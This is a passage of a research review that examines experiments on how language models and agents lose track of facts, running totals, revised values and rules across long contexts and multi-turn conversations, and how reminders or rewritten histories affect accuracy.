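In Weighted Summation, reading errors alone can limit the score. Suppose a model reads any one round correctly 90% of the time. If its errors on the two rounds are independent, it reads both correctly 81% of the time. Even with perfect arithmetic, it can't score much above 81%, and then only when errors happen to cancel, as in the example above. (If the errors tended to occur together, the limit would be higher, up to 90%.) With independent errors, a score of 65% would mean that the model got the arithmetic right in about 80% of the cases where it had the right figures. Calculating this requires knowing how accurately the model reads a single round.

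Count Correctness could supply a rough value for the missing figure, since it asks about the feedback from a single round, but the samples are too small for a reliable estimate. Each combination of format, vocabulary and length has about 14 Weighted Summation questions, and the concise sets have only 12 at 128,000 tokens. If a model gets half of 14 questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 26 points either way. Count Correctness has 25 questions per combination and a margin of about 20 points. If both scores were near 50%, they would have to differ by about 33 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pooling all eight lengths reduces the margin on Weighted Summation to about 9 points but hides any effect of length.

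Length can also harm the arithmetic directly, and more questions would not solve this problem. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compared how models reason about the same mathematics problems alone, with a long input, and in a conversation of several turns. With a long input, one model wrote 12% less text before its first candidate answer and 36% less after it than when it saw the problems alone. In the multi-turn setting, the reductions were 5% and 21%. The model was also more likely to stop once it had stated an answer instead of checking it. A slip in 6 + 4 that the model would have caught in a short context may therefore survive in a long one. Scoring by immediate cause would count this as a calculation deficit, even though the model had lost no fact and might well have been right at turn 2.

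Scores on the counting questions also depend on how much a model may write. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B, an open model, on counting in long inputs, with and without written reasoning. With a single item to count in a 100,000-token input, the model got 22 of 30 requests right without reasoning and 14 with it. Of the 16 failures with reasoning, 12 hit the limit of 4,096 output tokens, most of them while repeating the same phrases. In a separate run that used YaRN to extend the context window, reasoning gave higher average accuracy at every length. A low score on Count Frequency may therefore reflect the output limit or the lack of written steps as much as a failure to keep track of several facts at once. The scores in the table come from GPT-4.1, which is not trained to reason step by step before answering.

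### Symbols and added memory

When symbols replace the names, Intersection scores fall to nearly zero. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on what they already know about Pokémon and struggle when they have to track the state of the game from the log alone. The first half of this is convincing. The structure of the game is the same in both vocabularies, so a model that worked purely from the lists should do about as well with either. (Symbols may also be easier to confuse with one another than names, which would account for some of the drop.)

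The second half is harder to establish from a score near zero. Intersection gives no credit for partial progress, so a model that narrows a thousand candidates to two and picks the wrong one gets the same zero as a model that never opened the lists. A score near zero also can't fall much further as the log grows, so it can't show whether length or the number of turns hurt performance. Each combination has 50 Intersection questions, and even a score of 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate of about 6%.

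What would help is a score for the same model when memory isn't an issue. Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *AMemGym*, build one into their test of chat assistants. They give the assistant the true state of the user at the moment of the question, and treat its accuracy in that condition as an upper bound. The memory score is then

(accuracy − accuracy of random guessing) / (upper bound − accuracy of random guessing)

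Suppose a model scores 2% on Intersection with symbols, where guessing scores close to 0%. If it scores 90% when all the relevant lists are next to each other, its memory score is about 0.02, and the long log causes nearly all of the failure. If it scores only 4% with the lists together, its memory score is 0.5, and the main problem is that it can't intersect long lists of symbols.

Fang and colleagues also added external memory to the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They tried standard retrieval, which searches the log for passages similar to the question, and three dedicated memory systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS. None of them reliably helped. This is unsurprising for some of the questions, because every system returned only five records per question, too few to support a count over hundreds of rounds. In the example with three lists, a system that fetched only two would leave two candidates, however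 good its search was. Questions about a single round should suit retrieval better, but the feedback messages all look alike, so a search by similarity probably has trouble telling round 57 from round 58.

So the result is evidence against fetching a handful of similar passages, but weaker evidence against external memory in general. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a different design, in which a second model keeps the memory and decides when to remind the agent. In the runs inspected, reminders helped most when they brought back a specific fact or rule just as the agent was about to ignore it. One reminder of a policy clause stopped the agent from changing a basic-economy flight. Another, given while the agent was debugging a search pattern, showed that the current version broke one of the task's requirements. Both cases involve an agent breaking a constraint, which the guessing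 game doesn't test.

### Histories that the model did not write

With a simulator, every model gets the same log, every question has a known right answer, and a log of 4 million tokens costs little to produce. But the tested model reads the log of a game it did not play. The simulated player writes only stock phrases before each query, such as a remark that it is thinking and calling the tool. A capable agent playing for itself might keep a running note of the types it had ruled out. *AgentLongBench* gives models no chance to do this, so it may overstate how much information they would lose in their own runs.

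It may also understate the loss. An agent that misreads a clue in round 5 will base its later queries on the mistake, which will then shape the rest of its history. The simulator also drops conditions, but it does so at random and never because of a misreading. Cheng and colleagues argue more generally that a fixed history can't reflect the results of an assistant's own choices, and that developers who tune a memory system on such histories may improve the wrong things. In *AMemGym*, a simulated user opens each session with a prepared message, and the rest of the conversation depends on the assistant's replies. *LOCA-bench* (2026) does something similar for agents that use tools. It controls how much there is to find in the environment, and the context grows as the agent explores. But two agents then no longer read the same text, so a difference between their scores may come from how they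 explored rather than what they remembered.

### Newer models

The models that Fang and colleagues tested, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several smaller Qwen and GLM models, are now well behind the best. Retrieval from long contexts has improved a great deal since. In a test called MRCR, the model has to reproduce the reply to one of eight nearly identical requests in a long conversation. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 100% on contexts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on contexts of up to a million, compared with 91.5% and 73.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says that earlier models sometimes took a user's message in the middle of a task as a new goal and lost track of "the original request or earlier constraints", and that Astra does this less. The announcement gives no figure for that improvement and no score on *AgentLongBench*.

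MRCR asks for one passage at a time, so it measures something close to local retrieval. If each round of the guessing game were as easy to read as an MRCR passage, the ceiling on a two-round Weighted Summation question at the longest contexts would be about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 93% for GPT-6 Astra. For a ten-round question, Astra's ceiling would still be about 69%.

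## Experiments that hold retrieval or calculation fixed

The Weighted Summation score combines errors from misreading and from bad arithmetic. Several groups have built tests that separate the two, either by removing one of the steps from the model's task or by measuring that step on its own.

### A running total over many turns

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how long a model can keep carrying out a plan that someone else has made. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn the user names one or more of the words, and the model looks up their values and replies with the total of all the values so far. If D[k] is the value of word k, the total after turn t is

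S(t) = S(t − 1) + the sum of D[k] over the words named at turn t

starting from S(0) = 0. In the sample prompt, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the first reply should be 57. The next two words, "doubt" and "cable", are worth −64 and −32, which brings the total to −39. An agent that tracks its spending on a trip does much the same thing when it finds a price and adds it to what it has already spent.

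The first experiment used one word per turn and did not let the models write out any reasoning. All but the smallest models in two open families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3, got the first turn right almost every time. Qwen3-32B stayed accurate longest, but it still made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. In each family, the larger models stayed accurate for longer, although the task requires no knowledge that a small model lacks. Some failures were unrelated to memory. About one reply in ten broke the required format, and Qwen3-8B did so more often, by writing out the whole sum when the rules allowed only the total.

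Sinha and colleagues then tested the parts of the task separately. Models that only had to look up a word, or only had to add two numbers, stayed nearly perfect over long runs. Accuracy fell slowly when the user supplied the numbers and the model only had to add them to a running total. It fell faster in the full task, where the model also had to look up the numbers. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping the total up to date, a form of state tracking.

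This argument by elimination is incomplete. A model that looks words up perfectly when that is its only task may do so less accurately while keeping a running total, so a wrong total still doesn't show which operation failed. The additions also get harder, because the total moves away from zero and is typically several hundred after 100 turns.

### What a small error rate does to a long run

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its steps are independent of one another, and it never repairs a mistake. It then gets through t steps without an error with probability p^t. To find the length at which half of all runs are still free of errors, set p^t = 1/2 and take logarithms:

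t = ln(1/2) / ln(p) ≈ 0.693 / (1 − p)

This length is about 69 steps for a model with 99% accuracy per step and about 693 for one with 99.9%. The second model scores less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps, but it can work about ten times as long.

Real runs often depart from this formula. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, and at a steady 99% accuracy, half of its runs would have contained a mistake by turn 69. Instead, half contained one by turn 15 at the latest, which corresponds to a steady accuracy of about 95.5%. Its accuracy therefore almost certainly fell as the run went on.

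The formula can also underestimate how many runs succeed, because some runs are easier than others. If half of all runs are 98% accurate per step and the other half never go wrong, the average accuracy is still 99%. But 51% of all runs get through 200 steps without an error, compared with the 13% the formula predicts.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, compared the formula with results on a task in which the model does no arithmetic. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a standard function that turns text into a fixed-length code, through 196 successive tool calls. Exact tools did every calculation, while the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next and put them in the right places. At 99% accuracy per call, the formula predicts success in 14% of runs. On one provider's servers, the model returned the right code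 in 21 of 34 completed runs, or 62%, which corresponds to 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs on those servers ended with no code, some of them because they were development runs that were aborted. Counting all 71 as failures lowers the success rate to 20% and the accuracy per call to 99.2%.

The errors were not independent either. Seven of the longer runs skipped the same eight rounds of the computation, 40 through 47. If each round had carried the same small chance of error, the failures would have been scattered along the sequence.

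### Mistakes that lead to further mistakes

Sinha and colleagues suspected that models imitate their own past mistakes. To test this, they rewrote a model's past answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest update, so a model that started from a wrong total and added correctly still got credit.

With an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length accounted for some of the decline. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect in the same condition. But accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

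The scoring marks a model wrong if it silently corrects an earlier error in the total, because the corrected total isn't the previous answer plus the new value. This probably doesn't explain the result. Without written reasoning, even the largest of these models couldn't reliably add the values of more than about six words in one reply, so they could hardly have recomputed the total for a hundred words.

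Self-conditioning can't explain the whole decline, because it requires an error in the history and so can't cause the first one. Half of the Qwen3-32B runs had made their first error by turn 15, and something else, perhaps length, must have caused those errors.

A wrong value can also persist without causing any new mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a ledger one record at a time and number each reply. At about step 100, Serval changed the number in one of the model's replies to 10 more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. Sinha and colleagues' scoring would mark all the later replies correct, since each adds one to the number before it. For an agent on a budget, an inherited error like this may do more harm than a new one. If the agent records that it has spent $550 on the trip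 instead of $650, it can add the $280 hotel correctly, get $830 and book the hotel, even though the true total is $930.

Reasoning before answering removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models that Alibaba trained to reason. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting the Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards produces a model that favors completing the task over producing a likely continuation of the text. They also point out that the program deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which leaves the model less earlier text to imitate. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, even though the last answer is the natural starting point for the next one.

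Deleting old reasoning is sometimes harmful. When Pai and Xian did it, gpt-oss-120b broke down within the first 12 to 24 of its 196 calls. It also broke down early when they instead moved the reasoning into its visible replies. The information was then still in the context, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. The model may depend on finding its reasoning where it appeared during training.

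Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single reply. GPT-5 could add the values of 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. Sinha and colleagues then replaced the numbers with small matrices, whose product, unlike a sum, depends on their order. No model could multiply even two of them without written reasoning.

They also tried other repairs. Asking the model to recheck its total at every turn helped Gemma3 early on, but the extra text soon filled its context window. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked much better, because this task requires only the latest total from the history. An agent's program can't simply do the same, since dropping old turns would also drop a spending cap given at turn 1.

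Sinha and colleagues also looked for evidence in more realistic tasks by reading annotated agent failures from three benchmarks. They judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures on the respective benchmarks resembled self-conditioning, with the agent repeating an earlier mistake. But nobody had altered these histories, so an agent that repeated a mistake may instead have held the same false belief from the start.

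### Long inputs with the evidence in hand

Du and colleagues, whose masking experiment counts against dilution as a full explanation, tested whether a model that can find every relevant fact still does worse when the input is long. They split each problem into evidence and a question and put up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the two. The problems came from school mathematics tests, multiple-choice knowledge tests and programming tests. They also made up a fourth task, in which the model saw the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them.

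To check retrieval, the model had to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and any difference from the original counted as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, copied 97% of the multiple-choice problems perfectly, the same share as with no filler, but its accuracy on them fell from 63% to 39%.

The paper's summary gives losses of 13.9% to 85%. These are percentage points, and the range omits a slightly smaller loss of 12.3 points for Llama on school mathematics. The largest loss was on adding variables, where Llama's accuracy fell from 96% to 11%. Retrieval was imperfect on this task, since Llama copied only 83% of the problems exactly, but for at least 72% of the problems it could copy the text exactly and still got the answer wrong.

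However, the copying test was a separate request, and a model that can copy the evidence when asked may not use it when solving the problem. One example in the paper shows a different fault, in which the model retrieved a fact correctly and then contradicted it. The problem gave x1 as 100, x2 as equal to x1 and x3 as x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces. The model wrote that x2 equals 100, then wrote that it couldn't find x3 because it had no value for x2.

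Du and colleagues then made the filler less distracting and moved the evidence. The table shows the losses for the four tasks and two models (Llama and Mistral-7B) at 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Filler | Position of the evidence | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces | Before the filler, far from the question | 7 to 48 |
| Masked tokens, which the model can't attend to | Before the filler, far from the question | 8 to 50 |
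| Spaces | After the filler, next to the question | 7 to 20 |

They conclude that length alone hurts performance, even without distraction and regardless of how far the evidence is from the question. The experiments don't quite establish this, because no condition removed both distraction and distance. Masking removed the distraction but left the evidence 30,000 positions from the question. Moving the evidence removed the distance, but the model could still attend to the spaces. The loss in each condition could therefore come from the factor that remained.

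The table supports putting a reminder close to the decision. With spaces as the filler in both cases, Llama lost only 20 points on adding variables when the evidence was next to the question, compared with 48 when it wasn't.

Larger models of the time lost less accuracy. With spaces as filler, GPT-4o lost nothing on adding variables and about 7 points on school mathematics. Gemini 2.0 improved on school mathematics with the same filler. Du and colleagues did not check retrieval in these models, which sometimes refused to recite the text, so "perfect retrieval" in the paper's title applies only to the two small models.

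### Reciting the evidence and restating the state

If a long input hurts problem-solving more than retrieval, a model should do better when it retrieves the evidence first and then works from a short prompt. Du and colleagues tested this with two requests. The first asks the model to copy out the relevant evidence, and the second contains only the copied evidence and the question. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral-7B's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it got with no filler and a single request. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on question-answering tasks from RULER, a benchmark for long inputs.

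The first request, to recite the relevant facts, is the weak point for an agent. A mathematics question makes clear which facts it needs, but an instruction to book a hotel doesn't mention a price cap set sixty turns earlier, so the agent may not think to recite it.

The program around the model can restate the facts instead. Serval tested this on the ledger task, where Qwen3-8B normally counted 8,000 records without error. Adding a block of irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in all 20 runs, but did not clearly change how accurately the model copied and added the contents of the current record.

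In shorter runs of 200 records, the irrelevant text made the model miscount in 15 of 20 runs. When the program also stated the correct count before each record, the model never miscounted. When a neutral line of the same length replaced the count, the model miscounted in 19 of 20 runs.

A single reminder after the first error was much less dependable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 5 never returned to the correct count and 4 recovered for a while before going wrong again. In 4 others, the count stayed correct until the end.

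Repeating the rules of the task, rather than its current state, seemed to hurt performance. Serval's model also had to report any record it had already seen. In all 8 runs where the rules were repeated before every record, it made a mistake in this reporting within 25 steps, while in the ordinary runs it made none that early. This was a side comparison on a small model that answered without reasoning, but it is still a reason to test reminders, particularly long ones, before relying on them.

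### Values that the user has replaced

Suppose the user lowers the cap from $900 to $800 at turn 30. Both figures are now in the context, and the agent has to use $800.

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested this without any arithmetic. Models read a stream of updates to 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "landform", each of which received between 3 and 400 values in turn. The models then had to report the last value of every key. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates. Until accuracy collapsed, most wrong answers were earlier values of the same key. Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which old material disrupts the recall of new material. Among 30 open models, larger ones resisted interference better, but context window length made no significant difference.

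Telling a model to disregard all earlier values of a key improved accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and the errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. A staged exchange, in which the assistant appeared to have already answered a question about the earlier values, helped more. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45.

More updates also make the input longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the stream fixed and varied how many of the 46 keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two keys and less than 5% right with 46, so length isn't the only difficulty. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of the old values, because their number stayed fixed too, and only the number of answers the model had to track and give changed.

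*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of competing old values separately from the effect of length. One control kept the length, the values and the final update the same but renamed the variable in the earlier lines, so that the old values belonged to a different variable. Qwen2.5-7B stayed nearly perfect without competing old values, but its accuracy fell at the same lengths when they were present, and 331 of its 333 errors were old values of the variable in question. In a harder test with 256 old values, GPT-4o gave the current value in at most 4 of 36 cases, although it got all 36 right in each control.

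When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, it still held information about the current one. A simple classifier reading the model's final layer gave the current value an average probability of 85%. Guo and colleagues attribute the errors to attention dilution, in which several old values together outweigh the current one. Shifting attention toward the current value raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 42% to 89%. Reminders evidently help some models much more than others. Restating the current value before the question raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy only from 42% to 65%, but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-3B's from 16% to 99%.

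When a cap never changes, interference comes from later figures rather than earlier ones. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) compared both directions of interference in 39 models. In every model, old values interfered with new ones more than new values interfered with old ones. This suggests that a revised cap is at greater risk than an original one. More than 97% of the wrong answers carried no sign of uncertainty, so a user would get little warning of either error.

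### Later models

Strong reasoning models now make few or no errors on simple overwriting at these loads. In the test with 256 old values, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 cases correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 34 correctly. Wang and Sun had found little benefit from reasoning in the models of early 2025, some of which reached their output limit before answering.

Guo and colleagues also tested decisions under revised constraints, a task closer to what an agent does. In 24 scenarios, the model had to book venues or schedule sessions after a history in which budgets, capacities and other requirements had changed and some changes had been withdrawn. Four reasoning models each chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining responses were all missing, cut off or in the wrong form, so no readable response chose a worse option.

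The same group did find a task that newer models often failed, a shell game written as a warehouse or software log. Sixteen slots each hold an item, and 2,048 operations swap items among two, three or four slots at a time, though some operations are cancelled or apply only to a test copy. The model must say what one slot holds at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol got 9 of 40 right. Claude Opus 4.8 got 18 right and reached its output limit before answering in another 9 cases. Both models got all 40 right when the prompt listed the final contents of the slots.

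In one failure, Opus traced the item backward correctly through 210 moves, but misreading the next move led it to the wrong item. If that log is typical, a full trace has about 280 moves. By the compounding formula, 99.8% accuracy per move would then produce the 58% success rate that Opus had among its completed answers.

Saving the state along the way seems to help. In four pilot cases, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro got every answer right when the log included a correct list of the slots' contents before the last 512 operations. The models had no tools in this test, but an agent that can run code could replay the log exactly if it still has the log.

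### What the designs separate

| Experiment | Held fixed | Varied | Still mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, running total | The plan, the dictionary and the work per turn | Number of turns | Lookup, addition and carrying the total |
| Sinha and colleagues, planted errors | Number of turns | Share of past answers that are wrong | Imitating errors and being confused by a record that doesn't add up |
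| Pai and Xian | All arithmetic, done by exact tools | Whether and where earlier reasoning appears | Miscopied numbers, skipped steps and faults in the provider's service |
| Du and colleagues | The evidence and the question | Kind, amount and place of filler | Distance from the evidence and attention to the filler |
| Serval | Difficulty of each record | Added text and reminders | The information in a reminder and its wording |
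| Wang and Sun, fixed stream | Length and number of old values | Number of keys to report | Interference and the work of giving more answers |
| Guo and colleagues, renamed variable | Length, values and the final update | Whether the old values belong to the same variable | How similar the competing lines are and which of them is current |

None of these experiments varies how widely a fixed set of needed facts is scattered across the turns. Du and colleagues deliberately kept their evidence in one block, and in the counting and overwriting tasks the latest value is in one place. The experiments therefore measure several faults that could be mistaken for memory fragmentation, but they don't test fragmentation itself.

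## Experiments in which the constraint stays in the context

A direct test of memory fragmentation is to give a model the same requirements either in one message or across several, and compare the results. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) did this with about 600 tasks. Every requirement was still in the model's context when it gave its last answer.

### One instruction in several messages

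The researchers took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. One arithmetic problem asks how long Jay will need to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user's first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The hourly rate, the target and the melting rate follow in separate messages. In most of the tasks, a small language model plays the user and picks whichever piece fits the conversation best. The conversation ends when the tested model gives a correct answer or the user has no pieces left.

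For comparison, the model also gets the original instruction in one message and, in a separate test, all the pieces as a list in one message. If the model does as well with the list as with the original, the rewording didn't make the task harder.

Fifteen models attempted the tasks ten times in each condition. The tasks were to write Python functions, database queries, tool calls, table captions and summaries with citations, and to solve arithmetic problems. On average, the models kept 95% of their original-instruction score with the list but only 61% when the pieces came one at a time. GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 on database queries with the original instruction, 86.5 with the list and 46.0 when the pieces came one at a time.

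Laban and Hayashi also measured how much scores varied across the ten runs of each task. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, roughly the model's best result, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Suppose one model succeeds in six of its ten runs on every task, while another always succeeds on six tasks out of ten and always fails on the rest. Both average 60, but the first has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, while the second has an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0.

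Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. Most of the damage was therefore intermittent, and a model that failed in one run could often solve the same task in another with the same pieces in its context. But the difference between the two figures is partly due to how the measures are defined. Four of the six tasks are scored pass or fail. On those, anywhere from two to eight successes in ten runs gives a score of 100 for both aptitude and unreliability, so a fall from ten successes to three would count entirely as lost reliability.

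Setting the models' randomness to zero did not solve the problem. GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 with the original instruction but stayed around 30 in the split version. A one-word difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### Premature answers or lost constraints?

Several details of these results suggest that the model answers before it has the whole task and then builds on its wrong answer, even though the results look like evidence that models forget what the user said earlier.

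The loss can occur even in a short conversation. In another test, the researchers split 31 instructions into anywhere from two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with just two pieces, when the oldest requirement was only one turn old. Splitting the instructions further made little difference.

Models also did worse when they answered early. On the Python and arithmetic tasks, they averaged 30.9 when they first proposed a solution in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. With the original instruction, the same models averaged about 80 on these two tasks. This is a correlation, and harder problems may draw earlier guesses. However, the early answers did worse despite a scoring advantage, since a model that answers early gets more attempts, any one of which could end the conversation with a success.

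Answers grew longer as the conversation went on, and final answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to a complete instruction. Even the correct Python functions were 27% longer. Laban and Hayashi take this as a sign that models keep parts of their earlier attempts after new information has made them obsolete. Splitting the instruction did no harm on a translation task, where each message added two German sentences that a model could translate without guessing the next two.

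The strongest evidence comes from two conditions that repeat the user's earlier pieces. In one, the user restates all of them in an extra final message. In the other, each message repeats the pieces so far and adds a new one. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
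| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, all restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Each message repeats all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss, and part of that gain may come from the additional attempt it allows. The final message then contained the same pieces as the list, next to each other and in the most recent position, yet GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than with the list alone, and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower. This remaining loss must come from the conversation before the final message, either its length or what the model wrote in it, and not from requirements being scattered or distant.

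Two observations do resemble the loss of an early constraint. The first is that models largely kept to the summary task's 300-word limit when they received everything in one message, but often exceeded it over several turns. Laban and Hayashi do not report how often, because they shortened the long summaries before scoring them. Answers also grew from turn to turn, which could push summaries past the limit without any forgetting. The second is that summaries written at the eighth turn of the same task drew 20% of their citations from documents in the latest message and 8% from those in the second or third. But each finding appears in three documents, so a model can cite a recent one for something it first read earlier.

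Unlike these models, an agent with a $900 cap has the cap before it makes any booking, so it doesn't need to guess. The split conversations more closely resemble one in which the user mentions the cap only after the agent has proposed an itinerary.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, also locate the problem in the exchange between user and model. They argue that a partial request leaves the user's intent ambiguous, and that larger models or better training alone cannot close the gap. Training can narrow it, however. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained a model to maintain a short running memory, using arithmetic problems split into pieces. Its accuracy over several turns improved, including on harder mathematics and on questions about long texts. When given the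 full history, it also outperformed models trained on full histories. This suggests that the model had learned a better way to combine information, and was not just benefiting from a shorter input.

The size of the loss depends on the task. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split multi-step factual questions across messages and tested ten models. Scores fell by 17% when the models answered from what they had learned in training, by 11.7% when a program also searched a document collection using all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when the program searched with only the latest message. In that last setting, the early clues were in the model's context but not in the search query, so part of the loss came from evidence that never reached the context.

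### Replacing what the model said

If earlier replies cause the harm, removing them should help. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* on the same six kinds of task with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They kept the user's messages from a finished conversation, replaced every reply but the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

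All five models scored lower with split instructions than with complete ones, by 0.14 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the replies raised the average score by only 0.027, roughly a seventh of the average loss, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores on tool calls rose by 0.22, while scores on Python functions fell by 0.13, probably because an earlier draft of a function is useful even when incomplete. On pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 failures became successes, and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures.

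Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because a model can answer differently when it runs again on the same text. So in a check on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, Li and colleagues also regenerated the final answer with the history unchanged. Replacing the replies beat this control by 0.36. Repeating "Acknowledged" until it matched the length of each original reply worked just as well, so the benefit did not come from a shorter context. But the model had already done badly in these conversations, so the gain is weak evidence of how much replacing the replies would help in ordinary ones.

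The small average gain counts against the theory that premature answers fully explain the loss. Even with each of the model's replies replaced by the same single word, the models scored well below their results with complete instructions. This is close to a test of fragmentation alone, since the facts are scattered across the user's messages, the context is short and there are no wrong drafts. The test isn't clean, though, because some of the user's messages answer questions that have been removed, useful drafts are lost along with harmful ones, and the repeated one-word replies may themselves affect what the model writes next.

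Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong, and let the model continue from there. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. Most replacements changed nothing, and about one in nine made the score worse. The effect of a replacement hardly depended on how close the reply was to the end. Deleting the oldest replies first would therefore be a poor way to remove the harmful ones.

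Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found similar errors in real chats. A judge model flagged 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 for carrying over something unsuitable from an earlier reply. In one example, the user switched plotting methods and the model kept a setting that belonged to the first method. Replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length removed the problem in all 96 cases tested. This is good evidence that length alone did not cause the errors. It is less impressive as a cure, because a model can't carry over text that isn't in its context, and Huang and colleagues did not regenerate the same replies with the history unchanged.

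### Do prohibitions fade faster than requirements?

The split conversations reveal the task gradually. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Yeran Gamage instead gave agents all their rules near the start and measured how well they obeyed them later. This is much closer to the case of the overspent trip.

The agent helps a software team find out why a web application lost its connection to a cache. At turn 2, it reads a policy file with eight rules. Three require it to begin every response with "STATUS:", include the incident number INC-08453, and end with the tag AUDIT-OK. The other five prohibit bullet points, code blocks, headers, first person, and the word "however". After a few specific requests, the user keeps telling the agent to continue its investigation. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asks for a detailed report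 on the incident, and a program checks the report against each rule.

Gamage ran 4,416 trials with 12 models, using up to three versions of the setup. In the first, the agent has only its three basic tools. In the second, it also receives descriptions of 20 tools for managing cloud servers, about 10,000 tokens in all. In the third, neutral descriptions of similar length replace the cloud-tool descriptions, to separate the effect of content from the effect of length.

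Four models have results for each rule. Gemma 4 31B obeyed every rule in all 178 of its trials without added tools. The table shows the percentage of the other three models' reports that obeyed each rule at turns 5 and 25, also without added tools.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 |
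| End with AUDIT-OK | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 | 43 → 87 |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 60 → 10 | 77 → 63 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
| No headers | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 |
| No "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 |

Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements persist rests mostly on one rule, the ban on bullet points. Mistral's compliance with that ban did fall sharply, while its compliance with the incident-number requirement stayed at 100% in the same reports. But ten of the twelve compliance rates for the other four prohibitions were still 93% or higher at turn 25. The clearest exception was Mistral's rate for the ban on code blocks. Among the requirements, Qwen's AUDIT-OK tag had a lower compliance rate than any prohibition except the one on bullet points.

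Bullet points may also be a special case. A model is more likely to use lists in a detailed technical report, whereas it might not use the word "however" even if no rule forbade it. Every version of the experiment includes the rules, so we can't tell which prohibitions the models were obeying and which they had no occasion to break. The check for bullet points counts any line that begins with a hyphen or an asterisk and a space, even in a list that the agent quoted from a configuration file. A longer report also gives the model more chances to break a prohibition, but not more chances to omit an incident number.

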